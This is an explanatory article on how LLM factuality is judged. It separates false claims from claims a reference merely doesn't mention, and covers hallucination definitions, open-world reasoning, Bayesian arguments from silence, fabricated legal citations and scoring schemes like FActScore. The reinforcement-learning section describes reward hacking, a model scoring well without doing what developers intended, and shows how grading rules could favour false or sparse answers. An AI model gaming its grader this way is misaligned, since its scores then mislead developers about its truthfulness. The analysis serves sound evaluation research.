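# Unsupported and false statements in judging whether a language model told the truth

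## What is the difference between a false statement and an unsupported one?

A false statement doesn't match the world, while an unsupported one is missing from a particular text and may well be true. Large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, often make factual errors. To count these errors, researchers usually break an answer into claims, each a single statement of fact, and compare every claim with a reference such as an encyclopedia, a database, or a set of search results. A claim is supported if the reference states or implies it, contradicted if it cannot be true when the reference is right, and unsupported if the reference neither supports nor contradicts it.

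In *LLMpedia*, for example, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, with no search tool. The first subject was Vannevar Bush. The extract they print contains five claims: Bush was an American engineer, he headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) during the Second World War, he came from Everett, Massachusetts, he studied at Tufts University, and he proposed the National Defense Research Committee in 1940.

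Suppose a checker has only this dictionary entry: "Bush, Vannevar (1890–1974), American engineer, b. Everett, Mass.; head of the OSRD in the Second World War." The entry supports the claims about his profession, wartime post and birthplace. It contains nothing about his education or the committee, so those two claims are unsupported, though both are true. It contradicts none of the claims, but it would have contradicted a claim that Bush came from Boston.

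A longer reference also leaves some claims undecided. Saeed and Razniewski had a second model compare claims from the full article with Wikipedia's page on Bush. It classified seven in ten as supported, three in ten as undecided and none as contradicted.

### Truth and support are separate questions

Whether a claim is true depends on the world. How it stands to a reference depends on what somebody happened to write down. A new edition can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one overnight, and the claim is no truer for it. All six combinations can occur:

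| | The reference supports it | The reference contradicts it | The reference does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Bush came from Everett." The entry gives Everett. | "The OSRD no longer exists." A government directory from 1943 lists it as a working agency. | "Bush studied at Tufts." The entry has nothing on his education. |
| **False** | "Bush was born in 1891." A misprinted entry gives 1891. | "Bush came from Boston." The entry gives Everett. | "Bush was an undergraduate at Yale." The entry has nothing on his education. |

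Errors like the misprint in the table also occur in real sources. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored model-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography, written by PerplexityAI, a system with web search, credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala's *Kick* with several awards for a first-time director. A table on Wikipedia lists only one such award, but a sentence elsewhere on Wikipedia mentions several, so a checker who found only that sentence would have marked a false claim as supported.

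Outdated references produce the opposite mistake. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found outdated facts in the passages of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in the answer keys of several tests. A grader (the person or program that assigns the labels) who trusts such a key will mark an up-to-date answer wrong. A reference can also be wrong from the start. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text given to a model dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

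The Tufts and Yale claims get the same label, and even a careful reading of the dictionary entry can't separate them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in an automatic scorer that checks claims against web searches. The scorer gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds no support for it.

Some researchers, including Min and colleagues, argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a knowledge source that users consider trustworthy. This is practical because sources disagree and a score has to be measured against something. But taken literally, it makes the misprinted birth year truthful, and the Tufts claim would become truthful on the day an editor added a line to the entry. To avoid this, researchers commonly use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for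 agreement with a given source, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *ContextCheck*.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

The three outcomes have older names in natural language inference, a language processing task in which a system decides how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the pair is neutral. If the reference is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, entailment corresponds to "supported", contradiction to "contradicted" and neutrality to "unsupported".

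Whether a passage supports a claim doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model whether a passage supports, refutes or does not mention a claim. The sample passage is a biography of Barack Obama that wrongly lists him as the 47th governor of Illinois. The passage therefore entails that Obama governed Illinois, even though that claim is false.

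Neutrality is hard to separate from either entailment or contradiction. For entailment, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, use the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A direct quotation shows what the cat sat on. It follows by deduction that the cat is able to sit. It follows that an animal sat on the mat only if we also assume that cats are animals. All of these count as supported, and the researchers would like interfaces to tell readers which kind of support they are getting. The assumption about cats is harmless, but assumptions about what counts as a company "doing well", their other example, are much less so. Strict and generous checkers will therefore draw the line between supported and unsupported in different places.

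When judging whether a source contradicts a claim, it is easy to mistake a different fact for an incompatible one. Saeed and Razniewski instruct their checking model that "founded in 1850" refutes the claim that a school opened in 1920, whereas a text that only describes the school's location and art programmes leaves the date undecided. The two dates conflict because a school has only one founding date. Under the annotation rules in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), however, a report that the president ate at a restaurant on a Friday does not refute the claim that the president ate at a restaurant on a Tuesday, since both can be true.

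The same test applies to Bush. An entry that gives his birthplace as Everett contradicts the claim that he was born in Boston, because people have only one birthplace. But even an entry that listed Tufts would not contradict the claim that he attended Yale, since many people attend two universities, and Bush went on to MIT after Tufts.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers often call a model's errors hallucinations. The word first referred to machine translations unrelated to their source text, but work on summarization later introduced a distinction similar to the one between false and unsupported statements. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misrepresents information in the document, and extrinsic if it adds material that the document does not contain. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive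 Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of a document about an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a sentence about a flood that the document never mentions is an extrinsic one.

An extrinsic hallucination in this sense is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, whether or not it is true. One of the 2020 paper's examples is the year "2016", which appears in both the human-written summary and a model's. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the term "factual hallucinations" for correct additions that are not in the source, and suggests that they could improve summaries. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) keeps the old meaning, in which extrinsic statements cannot be verified from the source "but are not necessarily false".

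Other authors have let falsehood in, by several routes:

- *HuDEx* (2025) describes extrinsic hallucination as "unverifiable or nonexistent information", which puts a gap in the source and an invention under one heading.
- *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the bar from one source to any accessible source. Its example is a summary that places Europe's largest rainforest in Paris, which is plainly false.
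- *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs a made-up animal, a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters supposedly wiped out in 1885, with the claim that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, added to a summary of an article about Ebola. China did test such vaccines.
- *The Map of Misbelief* uses the term for a model that "fabricates or recalls incorrect facts".

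*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic hallucination" for both false and unsupported statements. Its introduction defines the term as plausible but factually incorrect information, and its review of earlier work defines it as output that cannot be verified from the training data.

Not all recent papers have followed this drift. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey from late that year, still warns that extrinsic hallucinations are often accurate. The drift arose partly because the original definition needs a source document, and a chatbot answering a question from memory has none. *HalluLens* (2025) instead treats the training data as the source for extrinsic hallucination. Under this definition, an answer that agrees with the training data but has gone out of date is false but not a hallucination. The definition is also hard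 to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in.

To interpret a hallucination rate, a reader has to know which definition of hallucination it uses. The statement that Bush studied at Tufts would count as a hallucination under some definitions but not others. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks that define hallucination differently is partly a comparison of definitions. In October 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reported that the field still had no agreed definition.

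### Closed worlds and open worlds

Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied what a checker should conclude when a record does not contain a statement. They distinguish two policies. The closed-world assumption treats the statement as false, and the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

A flight timetable calls for the closed-world reading. The airline lists every flight it sells, so a traveller who finds no three o'clock flight to Oslo can conclude that there isn't one. An encyclopedia calls for the open-world reading, because its editors never set out to record everything. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu. If a database lists 500 Dylan songs but not the anthem, the answer is only "maybe", unless the database names another composer for it. Basic facts can be missing too. *A Review of Relational Machine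 Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) cites a count in which 71% of the people in Freebase, a large public database, had no recorded place of birth, which a closed-world reading would wrongly take to mean that they had none.

Most references are complete for some kinds of fact and incomplete for others. A hospital's register of births, for example, may list every birth at the hospital but not every birth in the town. The local closed-world assumption therefore treats a missing fact as false only if the record covers that kind of fact completely. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, illustrate it with a piece of software awaiting release. The record shows that the software passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. If the list of approvals is complete, the software lacks approval; otherwise, its approval status is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation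 in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a cruder shortcut, which assumes that if a record gives at least one value for some attribute of a person, it gives all of them. This works well for birthplaces, but if someone attended both Tufts and MIT and the record lists only Tufts, the shortcut would count their attendance at MIT as false.

People who check biographies treat a fact's absence from the reference as evidence that a claim is false, without saying so. Min and colleagues sorted 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported, and labelled almost a quarter of them "page-level contradictions". Often no sentence on the page conflicted with the claim, but the checkers thought the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye had a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's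 mentions the other. That is fair evidence against the claim, since pages about films usually list the cast. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charity, which his page does not mention. This is much weaker evidence, because plenty of charitable gifts never reach an encyclopedia. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the reference records such facts when they are true.

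A model that is told the policy may still not follow it. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models the same small sets of facts three times, changing only the rule for missing facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of the individual questions correctly, but where the right answer depended on the rule, it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of cases. It had the most trouble with the local rule. When the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete, so that a missing fact counted as false, it was right 62% of the time and otherwise tended to answer "unknown". It made no mistakes when the facts stayed open. Two other models also leaned towards "unknown", and two weaker ones erred in both directions. Llama 4 Maverick answered almost everything correctly, so the questions were probably clear enough.

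Yin and colleagues describe checking a text against a supplied document as a "closed-world" setting, meaning that the checker may consult nothing else. In the sense database researchers use, the setting is open-world, because the labels separate "Not Attributable" from "Contradicted", so a claim the document doesn't address is not counted as false.

### Three kinds of unverifiable content

Papers use "unverifiable" for three situations that call for different responses.

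In the mildest case, a claim is unsupported because the chosen reference doesn't cover it, though another reference would settle it. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the website where readers can browse their articles, shows ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supports four and doesn't cover the other six, but a selection of other websites supports five of those six. Amatya and colleagues found the same effect across hundreds of biographies, where passages from the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web searches supported. "Unsupported" is the better word for such claims, because "unverifiable" suggests that they can't be checked, when the checker has only looked in one place.

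Available evidence cannot settle some claims. Bush either had eggs for breakfast on the day he proposed his committee or he did not, but presumably no record survives. Vague wording can also make a claim impossible to settle. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that an unidentified systematic review on a certain topic appeared in a certain journal in 2019. A checker can rarely prove that a claim belongs in this group, since an archive may open or a better search may succeed. In *LLMpedia*, 28% of a sample of subjects absent from Wikipedia had no usable web evidence, partly because the checker accepted only pages that passed a quality filter.

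Opinions, advice and fiction are unverifiable for another reason: they do not state facts that evidence could confirm. Song and colleagues object that earlier scoring methods extracted everything, even a remark that the plant pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape, and then penalised the model when no source supported it. Their own method skips such material, and found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) likewise instructs a model to remove anything subjective, evaluative, speculative or interpretive before checking starts, and adds that a statement's truth does not matter at that stage.

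An opinion can be unsupported even when no evidence could show it to be false. If a model summarises the minutes of a council meeting and adds that the decision was wise and fair, Yin and colleagues count the addition as a hallucination. A summary is supposed to report what the minutes contain, and they do not contain that opinion.

### Truthfulness, honesty and training by reward

A model is truthful when what it says matches the world. It is honest when it says what it believes or internally represents, though philosophers and engineers dispute the details. A model that learned the wrong birth year for Bush from a misprint and repeats it in good faith is honest but untruthful. Comparing its answer with a reference doesn't directly test either property, though agreement with a good reference is evidence of truthfulness.

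The distinctions matter in practice because developers train models on the results of such comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a grader turns the answer into a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, so that it does not lose its other skills. Chen and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of

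*r(x, y) − β · D*

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *r* the reward, *D* a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *β* the weight of the penalty. A common method samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation, works from stored pairs of answers and makes the better one of each pair more likely. In either case the model learns what the grader measures, and when it finds a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted, they call it reward hacking.

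Suppose the grader has only the dictionary entry on Bush, and the model writes four answers with one claim each. One possible rule gives a reward of 1 for a supported claim and 0 for anything else. Chen and colleagues instead give an answer 0 if anything in it contradicts the evidence and 1 otherwise.

| Answer | Label | Reward for support only | Reward unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush came from Everett (true) | supported | 1 | 1 |
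| Bush came from Boston (false) | contradicted | 0 | 0 |
| Bush studied at Tufts (true) | unsupported | 0 | 1 |
| Bush was an undergraduate at Yale (false) | unsupported | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A rule that rewards only supported answers in training makes the true answer about Tufts rarer, along with the false one about Boston. A rule that penalizes only contradicted answers makes the false answer about Yale more common, along with the true one about Everett. Neither rule can treat the Tufts and Yale answers differently, because the grader gives both the same label.

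## When does silence in the reference count against a claim?

The claims that Bush studied at Tufts and that he was an undergraduate at Yale get the same label, but a checker can still ask how likely such claims are to be true. The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" suggests that a reference that doesn't mention a claim is no help with this. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, used this argument against critics who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction there.

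Failing to find evidence for a claim can count against it, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. Inspectors who find no weapons have good evidence that there are none if they searched every place where weapons could be, but hardly any if they searched one shed. Similarly, a reference's silence counts more against a claim when the reference would be more likely to mention the fact if it were true. A film credit missing from Wikipedia therefore counts for more than a missing charitable gift, because Wikipedia covers film credits more thoroughly.

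### A formula for silence

For a given kind of claim, a reference's coverage, *c*, is the probability that it confirms a true claim, and its contradiction rate, *d*, is the probability that it contradicts a false one. The prior probability, *q*, is how likely the claim is to be true before anyone checks the reference.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 700 of them true, so that *q* = 0.7. A checker looks them up in a general encyclopedia with *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.4. The encyclopedia confirms 420 of the true claims and is silent on the other 280. It contradicts 120 of the false claims and is silent on the other 180. That leaves 460 unsupported claims, of which 280, or 61%, are true.

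The general formula follows the same steps. The share of claims that are true and meet with silence is *q*(1 − *c*), and the share that are false and meet with silence is (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

*P(true given silence) = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − d)]*

which is Bayes' theorem applied to silence. The table compares the encyclopedia with two other situations. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

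| Reference and claim | *c* | *d* | Unsupported claims per 1,000 | True ones among them | P(true given silence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General encyclopedia, ordinary claim | 0.6 | 0.4 | 460 | 280 | 0.61 |
| General encyclopedia, obscure person | 0.05 | 0.03 | 956 | 665 | 0.70 |
| Near-complete court register, cited case | 0.99 | 0 | 307 | 7 | 0.02 |

The encyclopedia's silence about the obscure person is almost no evidence against the claim, because the encyclopedia would probably have omitted it whether or not it was true. Silence in the court register is nearly a refutation, because the register contains nearly every real case, so a missing one is probably invented. This matters because no entry in it will contradict a false citation, since courts don't publish lists of cases they did not decide.

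Silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*), which is about 0.67 for the ordinary claim, 0.98 for the obscure person and 0.01 for the register. It counts against a claim only if *c* is greater than *d*. If the two are equal, silence changes nothing, and if *d* is greater, it counts slightly in the claim's favour. *d* may be greater for an archive of fact-checks, because journalists mostly choose false claims to check. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) reports that fewer than one in ten of the claims selected by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact in 2021 were correct. If a widely shared rumour is missing from such an archive, that may be slight evidence that it is true.

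The prior probability that a claim is true also matters, even with a very good register. If 99% of a careful lawyer's citations are real, one that is missing from the same register still has about a one-half chance of being real, because the register is about as likely to have omitted a real case as the lawyer is to have invented one.

The formula also assumes the reference has no errors, such as a misprinted birth year. If *a* is the chance that the reference contradicts a true claim and *b* is the chance that it supports a false one, then 1 − *c* becomes 1 − *c* − *a* and 1 − *d* becomes 1 − *d* − *b*. These corrections are small for good references.

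A bigger practical problem is that coverage varies within one reference. Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia had pages for only 56.7% of the subjects their models wrote about. Judging by Wikipedia's average coverage would make its silence about subjects without their own page look like evidence against a claim. The researchers therefore left those subjects out of the Wikipedia score and checked claims about them against other websites.

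### Arguments from ignorance and from silence

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. As Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out, logic textbooks have treated it as a fallacy since John Locke, but scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. If a drug harms no animal in a series of proper toxicity tests, researchers take that as evidence that it is safe, provided the tests would probably have revealed any harm.

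Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. For instance, the fact that nobody has disproved the existence of ghosts is a poor reason to believe in them, but this argument has the same form as the one about the drug. The two differ in how likely the missing evidence was to turn up.

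The philosopher Elliott Sober made the condition precise in 2009. He argued that failing to observe something is evidence against a hypothesis if the observation was more probable with the hypothesis true than with it false. His main example was fossils of intermediate forms between two species. Finding one strongly favours the view that the species share an ancestor, but not finding one only very slightly favours the view that they don't, since few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. Similarly, a line in an encyclopedia about an obscure person can settle a claim about them, but the lack of such a line is very weak evidence against the claim.

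The limiting case is Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to detect. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not it existed, so their seeing nothing is no evidence either way. People are right to doubt the teapot because its prior probability is tiny.

The slogan can be defended if "evidence" means only support that rests on measured probabilities. A checker who has never measured an encyclopedia's coverage has a reason to doubt a missing claim, but can't put an objective number on that doubt. This is a good reason to be cautious about the values of *c* and *d* above, but the silence still counts somewhat against the claim.

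Historians have their own version, the argument from silence, which infers that an event did not happen because the sources do not mention it. The historian Gilbert Garraghan set two conditions for it, in a passage that Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reproduces: the writer would certainly have known about the event if it had happened, and would certainly have mentioned it if they knew. Garraghan also objected to the name "negative argument" because it suggests that the writer explicitly denied the event. His objection rests on the same distinction as the one between an unsupported claim and a contradicted one.

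Few sources could meet the standard of "certainly". If we use probabilities instead, Garraghan's conditions become factors of the coverage *c*. Suppose a biographer had a 90% chance of learning a fact and a 90% chance of including it if they knew it, and the checker has a 90% chance of finding the sentence. Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An automatic checker that reads only a few retrieved passages may be much less likely to find the sentence, in which case its failure to find support is mostly evidence about its search.

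The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the everyday version, "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions:

- a source exists that the person relies on for such news;
- the source would reliably discover and report the fact;
- enough time has passed for it to do so;
- it has reported nothing;
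- the person would have noticed a report.

A claim about last week's election fails the third condition if the reference is a printed encyclopedia.

Silence counts more heavily against a claim when people care more about the fact. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a video asserting that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than the accepted 2.5 to 4. The lack of newspaper reports gives a viewer no reason to dismiss the claim, because newspapers wouldn't cover such a small change. The same is true of a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy thinks the limitation is minor, because people can still rely on hearing about big changes in the science that guides public policy. It is more serious for someone checking a language model, because long answers are full of details such as dates, middle names and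 minor job titles.

Levy adds that people can be wrong about whether they have this kind of coverage, and may find no sign of the mistake in their own minds. Checkers can make the same mistake, because a page that doesn't mention a claim looks the same whether its editors recorded every fact of that kind or almost none. To estimate coverage, a checker has to take claims already known to be true and count how many the reference confirms.

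Silence about one quality can even outweigh praise for another. Suppose a professor recommending James, a mathematics student, writes only that he is always punctual and polite. Those qualities count in his favor, but a professor who thought he was good at mathematics would have said so. Hahn and colleagues extended Bayes' theorem to cover such cases, and their version predicted well when weak praise would lower people's opinion of a candidate.

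Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that probability alone doesn't determine when an argument from missing evidence is justified. He says geologists who study the distant past make such arguments even when they had little hope of finding evidence. He thinks they are justified because the argument gives them something to investigate, such as whether later events could have destroyed the traces. That is a good reason to act on silence, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence. A checker could likewise treat an unsupported claim as a reason to look in another reference before deciding anything.

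### Invented legal citations

Courts now regularly see cases like the one in the third row of the table. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in its entry for *Mata*.

In December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions about invented material, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks there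 are not that many cases, all things considered. But he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so a fake citation that nobody noticed does not appear.

Checking whether a cited case exists is easy to automate. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. How much a flag means depends on the court. American federal courts keep their dockets and filings in one system, but most cases are filed in state courts, whose records are harder to collect. If a register contained only half of the real cases, failing to find a case there would lower the probability that it exists from 0.70 to 0.54, which is not grounds for accusing a lawyer of wrongdoing.

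The lookup shows only whether the case exists. Charlotin's database also has categories for false quotations and for real cases that lawyers misrepresented, and the right reference for checking those is the judgment itself. The closed-world assumption is safest when the claim is that a judgment contains a certain sentence, because the full text is a complete record and a missing sentence refutes the claim. But the missing sentence proves little about whether the quoted rule is good law, because another court may have laid down the same rule.

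The name of an invented case can also enter databases of real judgments when a judge quotes the fake citation to reprimand someone. A simple text search will then find the name, so a checker has to look for the decision itself, not just a mention of it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines how legal databases now represent such authorities.

Even when a case is certainly invented, it may be unclear who or what invented it. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that some of his hundred entries are suspected or disputed, and that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

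### When no document refutes a falsehood

Professional fact-checkers rarely have a complete register to check claims against. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people shared the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the vaccine. Glockner and colleagues point out that no document stated that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. Fact-checkers instead traced the claim to the belief that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and showed that this belief was false.

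To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking site, and read the articles about them. They set aside 25 that did not suit the comparison, such as doctored images and scam websites. This is how the journalists had refuted the other 75:

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showing that the reasoning or the reading of a source behind it was wrong | 35 |
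| Finding evidence that makes the claim impossible | 20 |
| Tracing it to a source that nobody should trust, such as satire | 14 |
| Pointing out that no trusted evidence supports it | 5 |
| Relying entirely on experts' statements | 1 |

A grader would count only about a quarter of the claims as contradicted. Knowing where the claim came from was essential for 49 of the 75, and a program given only the text of a claim doesn't have that information. Sorting the articles took some judgement, but in a small pilot two of the researchers agreed on nine claims out of ten.

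Discrediting the source of a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. No statistics existed to compare with the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, and fact-checkers rejected it because the figure came from a ten-year-old document of the American aid agency. That removes the reason to believe the figure and returns the claim to its prior probability. The prior is very low for a precise number with no evidence to support it, or for a claimed plan to kill half a million sharks. But it can be high for a more ordinary claim, such as that somebody gave money to charity, and discrediting the source would then prove little.

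The label can also change over time. Once a fact-check is published, anyone who searches later will find a document that contradicts the claim. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets used to develop automatic fact-checkers. Where the false claims came from real life, the evidence was either insufficient to refute them or had leaked from published fact-checks. Models trained on one large collection relied on the leaked evidence. Tests that include such evidence make *d* look higher than it is for a new rumour, when a checker is most needed.

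### What a burden of proof settles

Fact-checking organisations treat claims they can neither confirm nor refute in two ways. Snopes rates a claim "Unproven" when there is too little evidence to call it true but nobody can definitively prove it false. PolitiFact's published principles place the burden of proof on the person who makes the statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wants to hold chatbots to the same standards as people in public life, and the first criterion in its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is whether their answers contain "verifiably accurate claims".

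There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the speaker. A claim that takes seconds to make up can take days to refute, and the speaker should know where it came from, while the checker has to guess. If every claim stood until someone refuted it, lies would be safest on subjects that nobody had written about. An argument from silence can also treat the speaker as the reference. A speaker's failure to produce evidence can be evidence against the claim, since people with good sources can usually name them when asked.

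A burden of proof is a rule for what to do when a claim hasn't been proved, and it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. A criminal court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case, but nobody has to conclude that the defendant is innocent. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* defends some arguments from ignorance even where people would not have known the fact if it were true, so the force of those arguments has to come from something other than the evidence. Other philosophers treat the conclusion of an argument from ignorance as a presumption, which holds only until somebody learns more. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) mentions a recognised fallacy called "absolutizing the failure of defense", which is treating a speaker's failure to defend a claim as final proof that it is false.

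The three cases from the table show the difference. Suppose a newspaper editor thinks that printing a false claim does 19 times as much harm as printing a true one does good. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, printing it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 19 × (1 − *p*), which means above 0.95. The ordinary claim (0.61), the claim about the obscure person (0.70) and the court case (0.02) all fall short. A historian looking for leads might accept anything above 0.5 and follow up the first two. The two can agree on every probability and still set different burdens of proof. The editor is right to leave out all three claims, but would be wrong to print a correction declaring the one about the obscure person false.

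## How do annotation schemes score a claim the reference does not mention?

A grader who labels thousands of claims needs a fixed rule for unproven ones. Researchers write that rule into an annotation scheme, which lists the labels a grader may give and the formula that turns those labels into a score.

Suppose a model answers a question about Vannevar Bush with ten claims, and the grader has only the short dictionary entry on him:

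- The entry supports six claims: Bush was born in 1890, he died in 1974, he was American, he was an engineer, he came from Everett, and he headed the OSRD in the Second World War.
- It contradicts the claim that he died at the age of 79.
- It contains nothing about three others: he was an undergraduate at Yale, he studied at Tufts, and he proposed the National Defense Research Committee in 1940.

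| Rule for unsupported claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors (factual precision) | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 9 / 10 | 90% |

Eight of the ten claims are true, so the answer's real accuracy is 80%, which none of these scores matches. If the reference has no errors, real accuracy must lie between 60% and 90%, because factual precision treats every unsupported claim as false, and counting only contradictions as errors treats every one as true. Leaving out the unsupported claims assumes that they are true as often as the claims the grader could settle. This would overestimate accuracy for the general encyclopedia in the earlier calculation, where 78% of the settled claims were true but only 61% of the unsupported ones were.

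### Schemes with two labels

The 60% rule comes from FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues built for biographies in 2023. Their annotators first set aside claims irrelevant to the prompt, then labelled the rest "Supported" or "Not-supported". A response's factual precision is the share of these remaining claims that are supported. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answered, so refusals don't lower it. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

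The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. It probably made more false claims about people it had less information about. But Wikipedia may also have had less information about them, so more of ChatGPT's true claims would have been labeled "Not-supported". With only two labels, we can't tell how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

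SAFE, an automatic grader from 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model runs five searches for each claim and then decides whether the results support it. The search tool returns only short snippets of each page, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippets omit.

Google's researchers also count missing evidence as an error when they prepare some of their answer keys. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), annotators checked the answer key for a test of what models know from memory. They marked an answer "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if sources disagreed about it, or if they found no support for it. This strictness does little harm in preparing a key, because the team could correct or drop a doubtful question, but a grader who applies the same rule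 to a model's answer can mark a true statement wrong.

VeriScore, the measure by Song and colleagues, is easy to mistake for a three-way scheme. Saeed and Razniewski describe it as one and say that they took their own three labels from it. Song and colleagues do define three verdicts, and their human annotators used them on 320 claims:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
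| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, because the search results don't settle some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, because the results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore merged them with the inconclusive ones as "unsupported", leaving two labels. It therefore scores a claim the web does not mention exactly as FActScore scores one its reference does not mention, although the two methods extract claims differently. In this sample, the "unsupported" rate is close to the share of claims the web does not mention, but only because contradictions were rare.

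### A target number of claims

A model can get a high factual precision score by saying very little. If it answers the question about Bush with the single claim that he was American, it scores 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing the number of claims per response and the share of refusals next to the score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factual precision, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

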